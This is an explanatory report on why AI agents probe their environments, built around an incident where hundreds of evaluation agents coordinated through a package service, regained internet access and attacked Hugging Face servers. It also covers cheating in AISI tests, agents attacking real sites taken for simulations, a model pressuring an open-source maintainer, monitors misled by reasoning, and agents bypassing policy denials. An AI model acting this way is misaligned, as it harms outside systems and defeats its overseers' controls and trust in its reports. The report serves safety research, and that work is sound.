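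By the next day, agents stuck on their tasks had found a new way to leave messages. They then regained internet access and found exposed Hugging Face credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion a day later.

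An outside investigation of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

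Many agents ended up at the package service. According to Wijk and colleagues, those that tried to cheat through it usually had impossible tasks. Because ExploitGym uses existing software, a stuck agent often thinks of downloading a different version of the program or looking up instructions for exploiting it, and both ideas lead to the package service. Where an agent probes therefore depends partly on what the task suggests and which tools are available.

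The agent that started the main board shows how hard it is to say what triggered the probing. It was looking for useful code on the package service when it discovered that it could write there, and it tested the limits of this ability. It was probably struggling with its task from the beginning, but it didn't conclude that the task was impossible in the intended way until about seven hours later. It then posted a request for help.

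Once the board existed, agents had other reasons to misbehave. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in, usually soon after finding the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

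Many agents also already had an unintended way to work out the correct flag. They wrongly believed that the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, would reject a flag obtained that way, so they attacked Hugging Face, largely to find clues about the scorer. Impossible tasks help explain how agents found the package service and each other, but they explain much less about why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

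### The 198 unsolved tasks

OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This association is very strong, but it concerns unsolved tasks rather than broken tools. An agent can fail because its tools don't work, the task is impossible, or the task is too hard for it. On many of the 198 tasks, every tool call may have worked as intended even though the attack on the target program failed.

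It also isn't clear how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that the intended flaw can't be exploited in 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs. If the same share of tasks were impossible, that would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. Either the estimate is too high or models had already found correct answers to some impossible tasks in unintended ways.

Part of the association would exist even if failure had no effect on an agent's behaviour. An agent stops working once it solves its task, so the agents still running after many hours are mostly those with unsolved tasks. These agents have more time to come across a message board, whatever their reason for looking around.

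OpenAI's results on reasoning effort raise the same problem. The company gave some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow, and found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when they could work for longer. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of finding the board each hour, it would have about a 10% chance of finding it within ten hours and a 63% chance within a hundred. Participation would rise steeply with working time even though the agent never became more inclined to explore.

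OpenAI also reports that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working. That would be better evidence that repeated failure changes behaviour, especially if the number of such actions per hour rose during a run. An increase in the share of agents that ever joined the board can't show this.

Most agents with unsolved tasks probably never reached the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000 and they were divided evenly among the tasks, about 4,400 had a task from the unsolved group. Even if all 1,200 participants came from that group, they would make up only 27% of it. The rest may have had less time or probed something else without finding the board.

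The independent investigation can't show what those agents did. OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts it shared by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so Wijk and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that failed and stayed away from it. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warned that these agents made errors.

The evaluation was also unusual because the agents were instructed to hack and worked without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that its product instructions greatly reduced attacks on infrastructure. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It is more plausible that several factors were necessary than that failure alone caused the incident, but the incident doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

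### How training can reward probing

OpenAI's evidence from training is more directly about failing tools. Its researchers reviewed models' written reasoning from past training and found that out-of-bounds probing increased during a run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Agents searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of their tools. This probing was "particularly prevalent" when expected tools or internet access were unavailable or not working properly.

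In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time on a simulated social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely, discovered that its browser had excessive permissions, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a positive reward for completing the task.

The reward matters because, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In a common version, how strongly training adjusts the model depends on how far an attempt's score is above or below the average for the same task.

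Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task with a broken tool. In 98 of them, it reports the problem, gives up or answers wrongly, and scores 0. In the other two, it probes the system, finds a way around the broken tool and scores 1. The average score is 0.02, so training reinforces each successful attempt with a strength of 0.98 and discourages each of the others, including honest reports of the broken tool, with a strength of only 0.02.

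If the tool works and 90 of the 100 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.9. A detour that also succeeds is then only 0.1 above average, so training reinforces it about a tenth as much as when the tool is broken. A few broken tasks can therefore strongly reinforce probing.

In this example, failed probing scores 0, the same as giving up, so the model has little reason to learn restraint unless the grader also looks at how it attempted the task. If clearly reporting the broken tool also scored 1, working around it would no longer have an advantage.

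Fixing one weakness may not remove what the model has learned. Training reinforces the whole successful attempt, including the early steps when the agent looked around. Those steps can be useful in many environments, even if the weakness the agent found exists in only one. OpenAI's internal model had trained while agents could use the package service as a message board. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents running that model found another way to communicate within about a day. This is what one would expect if the model had learned a general strategy, though OpenAI didn't compare it with a copy trained without the message board.

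Training can reward probing even when no tool fails. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. The testing tool worked and the task was possible in principle, but cheating was easier. The agent found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the hidden program, copied the program into its answer, and received a reward.

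OpenAI's explanation fits both examples, and the basic mechanism is well understood, but it is less certain how much the mechanism contributed to the incident. The researchers had improved their monitoring to detect behaviour they already knew about from July, and the model was gaining other abilities during the same training run. To isolate the effect of the broken tasks, they would have needed a similar run with working tasks. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later behaviour.

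### Cheating in AISI's evaluations

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) looked for unauthorised behaviour in a larger set of tests. Models had to hack within set limits to find a flag in a simulated environment. AISI counted an action as cheating if the model took it as a shortcut to the goal and it was outside the task's scope or against the rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

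All five models tried it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. But the rates include more than probing. Some models attacked systems that weren't their target or examined the evaluation software for leaked solutions. Others searched the internet for an answer, which doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the sandbox.

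AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. If capability and a hard task were enough to produce cheating, the more capable models should have cheated more often. AISI concluded that developers' training methods have a substantial effect, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of reinforcement.

In the most serious case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

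As in the 2024 case, an accident made a hacking exercise unsolvable, and the model turned to the systems that ran the test. Investigators notice cases like these, but an agent that just reports a broken task doesn't trigger an alert. To estimate how often broken tasks lead to probing, AISI and OpenAI would also have to count the broken tasks where the agent didn't probe.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal its motive. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning and didn't reliably acknowledge it when asked. OpenAI's reviews of past training may therefore have missed some probing. If models wrote more openly about what they were doing when a tool failed, the reviews would also overstate the difference in probing between broken and working tools.

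### Impossible coding tasks

Researchers can make coding tasks impossible on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of large coding tasks.

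Zhong and colleagues also varied how much failure the agents encountered. When agents could submit their work several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. This is one of the few direct comparisons, and the effect is small. The extra submissions also gave agents more chances to cheat and more information about the tests, so the increase may not come entirely from failing.

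Letting the agents stop had a much larger effect on some models. When they could report that a task was faulty and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The tasks were still impossible, so much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models seems to have depended on having no acceptable alternative.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on similar tasks and examined what happened before each cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. If a long series of failures makes an agent more likely to cheat, cheats should tend to follow longer runs of failed tests.

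Ghosh compared 55 runs with cheating to 305 without and found no such pattern. When one run was picked at random from each group, the cheat had followed the longer series of failures about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The uncertainty range was 41% to 62%, so a modest effect is still possible. Half of the cheats occurred by about the fourth turn, and in 16 of the 55 runs the agent wrote the cheat before running any tests. Ghosh planned this analysis only after collecting the data.

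The agents usually read the tests, noticed the contradiction and wrote code to get around it. They could see that an honest solution would fail without having to try one. This suggests that researchers should consider what an agent expects as well as how many errors it has received.

These results are evidence against a simple link between repeated failure and cheating, but they are weaker evidence about probing. None of the 55 cheats involved tampering with the software that ran the test. Ghosh's agents had at most 30 turns and 15 minutes, and the test file offered an easy shortcut. Some ExploitGym agents worked for days on tasks with no obvious shortcut, so they had much more reason and opportunity to look beyond the task.

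Ordinary work can also resemble probing in Ghosh's logs. In five of 202 honest runs, agents tried to use the network, although the sandbox had none. At least some of these agents were only trying to install a common mathematics package. Counting every blocked connection as an attempt to explore the network would therefore overstate how often agents probe.

### Other responses to a failed tool

An agent whose tool fails may not probe or cheat. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, some agents kept repeating a failing call or drifted from the original goal, while others invented a result.

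*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied invented results in isolation. The model had to call a tool to obtain an exact value, but the tool returned nothing usable. A judge classified the answer as an honest report, a hedged answer, an unfaithful refusal or a fabrication. The instructions that reduced fabrication worked because they named something the model could do instead of answering. Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a legitimate alternative, the option to stop, although the problem in their experiment was cheating.

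The available tools probably influence how an agent responds to a failing tool. A chatbot that can call only a weather service has almost nothing to explore, so it may invent a temperature, while an agent that can run commands on a computer can inspect files and network settings. A low rate of probing in a test with few tools is therefore weak evidence of how an agent with many tools would behave.

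### What a controlled test would vary

To find out whether failures cause probing, researchers could give the same agent the same task many times and randomly decide each time whether a tool works. Parts of this setup already exist. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* provides eight tools, nine types of fault, and control over how long a fault lasts. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) matches faults with denials, so the agent meets the same obstacle with a different stated reason.

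The test would also have to vary the conditions that occurred together in the Hugging Face incident:

| Condition | Versions to compare | What the comparison would separate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Working, temporarily broken, permanently broken, forbidden | Faults from denials, and brief failures from lasting ones |
| Difficulty | Easy and very hard tasks with working tools | A failing tool from a task that is merely hard |
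| Budget | Minutes, hours, days | A stronger inclination to probe from more time to do it |
| Subject | Hacking, spreadsheets, research | The effect of failure from instructions to look for weaknesses |
| Way out | An option to report the problem and stop, or none | Failure itself from the lack of an acceptable alternative |
| Other agents | Alone, or with messages from others | An agent's own response from the influence of its peers |

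Testing every combination would take 288 sets of runs, so researchers would probably start with the tool, the budget and the way out. They would have to keep the instructions and safeguards the same across runs. In Ghosh's experiment, adding one sentence saying that a person would review the work cut Sonnet 5.5's cheats on 60 tasks from 22 to six.

The researchers would also need to define probing before they began. Checking whether a broken tool has restarted is part of the task, but listing unrelated machines on the network usually isn't. The people who label the actions shouldn't know whether the tool was working. The researchers could report the number of probing actions per hundred calls, so that long runs don't look worse just because they contain more calls. A sandbox with harmless decoy services would give the agent something to find without putting a real system at risk.

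Such a test needs many runs. If agents probed in 10% of runs with working tools and 15% of runs with a broken tool, researchers would need nearly 700 runs under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. AISI had 475 runs per model.

Testing the effect of training would be harder. Developers could train two copies of a model the same way, except with the broken tasks repaired or removed for one, and then test both with working and broken tools. If the copy trained on broken tasks probed more than the other only when a tool failed, it would have learned a response to failure. If it also probed more when everything worked, it would have learned a broader habit, and repairing tools after training wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

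Few people outside the companies could run this experiment today. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model in the incident, and their investigation did not cover how its behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

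## How accurate are the agents' inferences?

An agent that probes its surroundings can still draw the wrong conclusions. The best recent models can learn enough about an unfamiliar network to break into it without help, but other capable models have mistaken real companies for parts of a test. Hundreds of agents also organised their work around a check that didn't exist.

### The Zero Energy network

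AISI tests models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised Zero Energy, the hardest of these, without human help in every completed run.

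Earlier ranges contained a weak path that AISI had built in for models to find. Zero Energy has no such path and follows many recommended security practices. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin also gives the time and cost:

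| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve runs is also a small sample, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 about once in 20 such tests.

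Even so, the result is strong evidence of skill at inference. Because no route was planted, a model has to work out how the network is connected and where it might be weak. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses and running experiments to test them, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before. To succeed, a model must end up right about every part of the network its route depends on.

The success rate doesn't show what share of the models' guesses were correct. A model may have made many wrong guesses during a 15-hour run, where a bad guess on a range wastes only time and money.

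### Other network tests

Irregular tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's own set of simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. Sol never solved Zero Energy, so a high score on one set of simulated networks doesn't guarantee success on a better-defended one. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges and never successfully attacked a fully hardened target.

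These scores all measure whether an attack worked. To measure the accuracy of the inferences, testers could ask an agent to write down its map of the network at several points during a run, with a probability for each claim, and compare each map with the real layout. This would show how often an agent is confidently wrong, even in runs where its attack succeeds.

### The check that agents expected

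Agents were confidently wrong on a large scale during the Hugging Face incident, when they believed that the scorer would reject the flags they had already worked out.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents expected the scorer to check first that the flag was correct. A language model would then read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, to see whether the agent had obtained the flag through the intended software flaw. The agents thought the model would look for the first place the flag appeared and disqualify any agent that had obtained it another way. They called an agent that had seen the flag early "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look.

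The agents based this belief on the ExploitGym paper. The paper was a sensible source, but a company that runs a published benchmark can score it differently from how the paper describes. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't implemented the second check, so the flag the agents already had would have passed.

The agents did a great deal of work based on this mistake. The board carried more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Group projects about the supposed check made up most of the activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began.

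The agents failed many times during this period, but few of the failures could have exposed the mistake. An agent that can't exploit a program learns something about that program, and one that searches another company's servers for details of the scorer and finds none learns only that the details probably aren't there. Both failures would have happened whether or not the check existed.

An agent that expected disqualification also had a reason not to try the most direct test, which was to submit the flag and see whether it passed. Even if one had tried, the others might not have learned the result, because agents seem to have stopped running once they submitted an answer.

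The message board probably made the belief harder to correct. The agent that started the board told a newcomer that the scorer was strict, and the newcomer later coordinated the work of hundreds of others. An agent that arrived after that could have taken so many others acting on the same assumption as strong evidence for it. But if they all relied on the same paper or on each other, their agreement added very little evidence.

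### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In July 2026, agents also misjudged where a test ended. OpenAI (2026) describes a case in which Irregular asked OpenAI models to find hidden information in a simulated environment. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In one test, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain. A model found the real website, took it for the simulated one and broke in through a basic weakness. It also found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular hasn't identified any effects beyond the site's own data.

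The model had been told that it had no internet access, so it followed that any website that answered must be part of the simulation. The site also had the expected name and an easily exploited weakness, as a practice target would. To reach a different conclusion, the model would have had to question its instructions, and the successful attack gave it no reason to do so.

Four similar incidents involved Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs in which the models were wrongly told there was no internet access. The models made different kinds of mistakes.

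Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack the company because it could reach it from the exercise and the fictional target had the same name.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real. Most of the evidence indicated that it was, but the model concluded it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped the attack. Stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

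Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. To find out whether the evidence had been unclear, Anthropic showed the tool results from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run.

That comparison suggests that the model could interpret the evidence but did so badly while pursuing the task. The earlier context also included an instruction that there was no internet access, which could explain some of the difference. That instruction is a less likely explanation for the results of a second experiment, in which researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it barely changed its actions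 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later decided that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the agents in the Hugging Face incident, although the amount of work they put into the supposed check is separate evidence that they took it seriously.

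Cases this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to make this kind of mistake, so the search is weaker evidence of how often models make it when they have the chance.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI had its own incident in the same month, while comparing two cyber ranges. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, one of seven models tested, took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

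In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, and none of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox.

In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the rules. AISI thinks this encouraged more extreme methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Mythos 5 also mistakenly described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise.

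Sol took one action partly to learn about the hidden network. According to OpenAI, the model checked whether a machine inside the range was contacting an outside service, using an access token that another agent had left in public. The task didn't require this. The prompt identified the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet, so the agents had to infer part of the boundary.

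### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the transcript of the worst case and stopped it just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would do harm and whether the rules allowed it.

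After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as out of bounds and harmful to a real person. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Better evidence about the maintainer changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. Poor inference alone can't explain the incident, because if it could, the actions should have changed too. A model's answers about its surroundings may therefore not predict what it will do there.

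Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said it would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing it. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

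### Clues that fit both explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. A machine in the test network also regularly contacted GitHub, which hosted the project. The model took this as a strong sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although a machine can contact GitHub for many other reasons.

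A few mistakes like these can make a model far too confident. Suppose it initially assigns a 20% probability to the maintainer being simulated, which is odds of 1 to 4. A clue that is equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated should leave those odds unchanged. If the model wrongly treats the clue as three times as likely in a simulation, the odds rise to 3 to 4. After three such clues, they are 27 to 4, or about 87%, when the probability should still be 20%.

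Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid reasoning, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. That view also happened to allow the attack to continue. Random mistakes would partly cancel out, since some would make the maintainer seem more real and others less. All the models tested gave some invalid reasons of this kind, and Mythos 5 gave them most often.

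### Evidence that agents overlook

An agent can also fail to use evidence it has come across. To study what they call environmental curiosity, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions in three benchmarks (*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, April 2026). In two of them, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, which tests everyday tasks such as managing emails, it was a command documented as returning the complete solution. The researchers counted how often agents came across the solution and how often the agents opened or used it.

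| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The gap was widest for gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld, where the documentation appeared in 98% of runs but the model used the command in only 0.5%. The model often needed the help, since it completed only about 41% of the original tasks.

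Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents mostly look for information they expect and rarely change their plans when they find something else. Some agents might also have ignored the solution because using it looked like cheating, and a low rate of use fits both explanations. But the rate also depended on the reasoning setting and the available tools, which have little to do with honesty. In Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, it opened or used it 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest. On SWE-Bench Verified, giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had seen, perhaps because they started editing without looking around first.

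Defenders can't rely on agents overlooking things, because repeated attempts make discovery more likely. One version of Command A Reasoning used the planted AppWorld command in 6.3% of single attempts, but with ten attempts at a task, the chance that at least one used it was 41.5%. On Terminal-Bench, the chance rose from 50% to 93%. When a company runs thousands of agents that can share what they find, as in the Hugging Face incident, only one may need to investigate for the others to learn what it found.

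In *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026), Ye, Shi and colleagues tested how well agents explore without a task. They put agents in three text-based worlds, including a simulated household and a crafting game with hidden recipes, and gave them up to 100 steps to learn as much as they could. An agent's score was the share of a fixed list of facts and places that it discovered, so finding 12 out of 40 would score 30%.

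A wide range of open-source models explored poorly. They stopped early, covered little of the environment or kept returning to the same few places. Training them to complete tasks didn't reliably help, but rewarding them directly for exploring did, and it also improved their performance on later tasks. The score counts what an agent finds and doesn't penalize false conclusions, so an agent could score well and still misunderstand what it saw.

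OpenAI, by contrast, found that training can encourage agents to probe. The results may differ because the training rewarded different behaviour. In OpenAI's broken tasks, agents sometimes succeeded only because they explored. If an agent can complete a task by following a familiar routine, exploring just uses up steps.

Both studies used models much weaker than those that solved Zero Energy. Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning. Ye and colleagues mainly used small open models with four to eight billion parameters, but also tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newest models may overlook much less, but neither study shows how much less.

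### When a wrong map is as dangerous as a right one

An agent is more likely to correct a mistake that makes something fail. On Zero Energy, an attack based on a wrong idea about a machine usually won't work, so the agent has a reason to reconsider. But if an agent wrongly assumes that a real website is part of the test, breaking into it works the same way, so the mistake doesn't cause a failure. Agents can become very good at working out how systems are built while remaining unreliable about who owns those systems and whether they have permission to attack them.

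Accurate inferences help an agent reach a system, but an agent that infers wrongly may see no reason to leave the system alone. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. More accurate inferences would have prevented harm in that case, although the experiments with Mythos 5 show that accuracy isn't always enough to prevent it.

An agent's wrong inferences about its environment can also mislead the people and programs that supervise it. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

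In the Hugging Face incident, the agents might have done less damage if they had understood the scorer correctly. They could have submitted the flags they already had, which would have given OpenAI some false test scores. Instead, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many runs had ended and partly because the agents had found nothing that helped. Hugging Face would have had little reason to expect an attack to find out how OpenAI scored a test.

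## How much should an error message tell an agent?

Published advice is split on how much detail error messages should give agents, and there are good reasons on both sides. Some of the agents in these incidents did damage because they knew too little, but AISI's experiment with OpenClaw showed how quickly an agent can work out its surroundings from ordinary technical details.

### Conflicting advice

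Security guidance favours short, vague errors. SI-11, the error-handling control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls for messages that give people what they need to correct a problem without revealing anything an attacker could exploit. It also restricts who may see them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used advice on software security, tells developers to show users a generic message and keep the technical details in a server log.

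Guidance on building tools for agents recommends more detailed error messages. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* favors messages that communicate "specific and actionable improvements, rather than opaque error codes or tracebacks". The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) says that tool execution errors contain "actionable feedback that language models can use to self-correct". An accepted proposal for the protocol, *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, extended this to invalid inputs so that models could identify what was wrong with a call and fix it without human help.

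Both sides would leave out a traceback, or stack trace, because it helps attackers and is hard for an agent to use. Anthropic also advises against returning low-level technical identifiers, because Claude makes fewer mistakes with meaningful names. The two sides disagree about details that help an honest agent and an attacker equally, such as the list of valid values, the name of a missing permission or another way to finish the task. SI-11 doesn't resolve this, because the information someone needs to correct a problem is often what an attacker could exploit.

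### What informative errors are worth

Researchers measure the value of recovery advice with benchmarks that break tools on purpose. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks while some tool calls timed out, rejected the agent's credentials or returned wrong data. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

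On a separate set of retail tasks, a four-billion-parameter model succeeded 64.3% of the time with working tools and 20.1% with unreliable ones. Chen and colleagues then gave it written advice on which tools could replace others, when to retry, and how often agents had recovered from each kind of failure. Its success rate with unreliable tools rose to 36.9%. A model twice the size gained only six percentage points. The advice was in the model's context, not in the error messages, so operators can provide some of this help without revealing more in every error.

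*Same Error, Different Recovery* tested giving models advice after a tool call failed. A software layer detected failed calls and added a note that repeated the error, with an instruction to retry, correct the call, or stop and tell the user. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, these notes raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. They made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, perhaps because fixing one step of a long task often doesn't fix the final result.

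The layer had to infer the type of failure from the error text. It gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A program that was given the type of each fault scored another 16.8 points higher than the layer with the smaller models and 18.5 points higher with the larger ones.

This suggests that a little information can be very useful. The layer sorted errors into four kinds: temporary, fixable, unrecoverable and unclear. A label with four possible values carries at most 2 bits, far less than free text can. It mostly indicates what the agent should do next, and reveals little about the machines behind the tool. But the models still had the original error text, so the experiment doesn't show that the label alone is enough. An agent with a fixable error also needs to know which value to change.

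Other experiments cited in *Same Error, Different Recovery* give mixed evidence on how much detail helps. In one, feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks a model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. In another, raw database errors worked about as well as feedback that drew on the database's structure.

Benchmarks can also reward the wrong behaviour. The faults in Chen and colleagues' benchmark include authentication errors, and the agent is supposed to switch to an equivalent tool if the original stays blocked. *From Denial to Detour* points out that this rewards agents for working around an access error. Doing so is correct if a credential expired by accident, but not if somebody revoked it. An agent trained on such tasks might learn to treat refusals as obstacles to work around.

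### One sentence after a denial

*From Denial to Detour* tested what happens when a recovery hint comes with a refusal. In each of its 43 scenarios, a user asks for something, the first tool call fails, and a second tool could produce the same result. The researchers varied the stated cause of the failure (a policy denial, a fault, or no cause given) and whether a message mentioned the second tool. The agent should use the second tool after a fault but stop after a denial, because the policy forbids the result whichever tool produces it.

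The main study covered nine models and 23,056 runs. Without a hint, the agents largely distinguished denials from faults. Every model was less likely to use the second tool after a denial than after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points.

Adding a one-sentence recovery hint to the denial raised the rate at which seven of the nine models worked around it from 3–30% to 46–100%. The agents did this even though the denial stated that the harness's policy had refused the call. Averaged over all nine models, agents worked around high-risk denials, such as a refusal to expose customer data, about as often as medium-risk ones (62% and 60%).

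The other two models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash, usually did not follow the hint after a denial. This may be partly because they switch tools less often in general, since they recovered from only 62% and 43% of faults when a hint was available, compared with 84–99% for the other seven. None of the nine models had both a low workaround rate and a high recovery rate.

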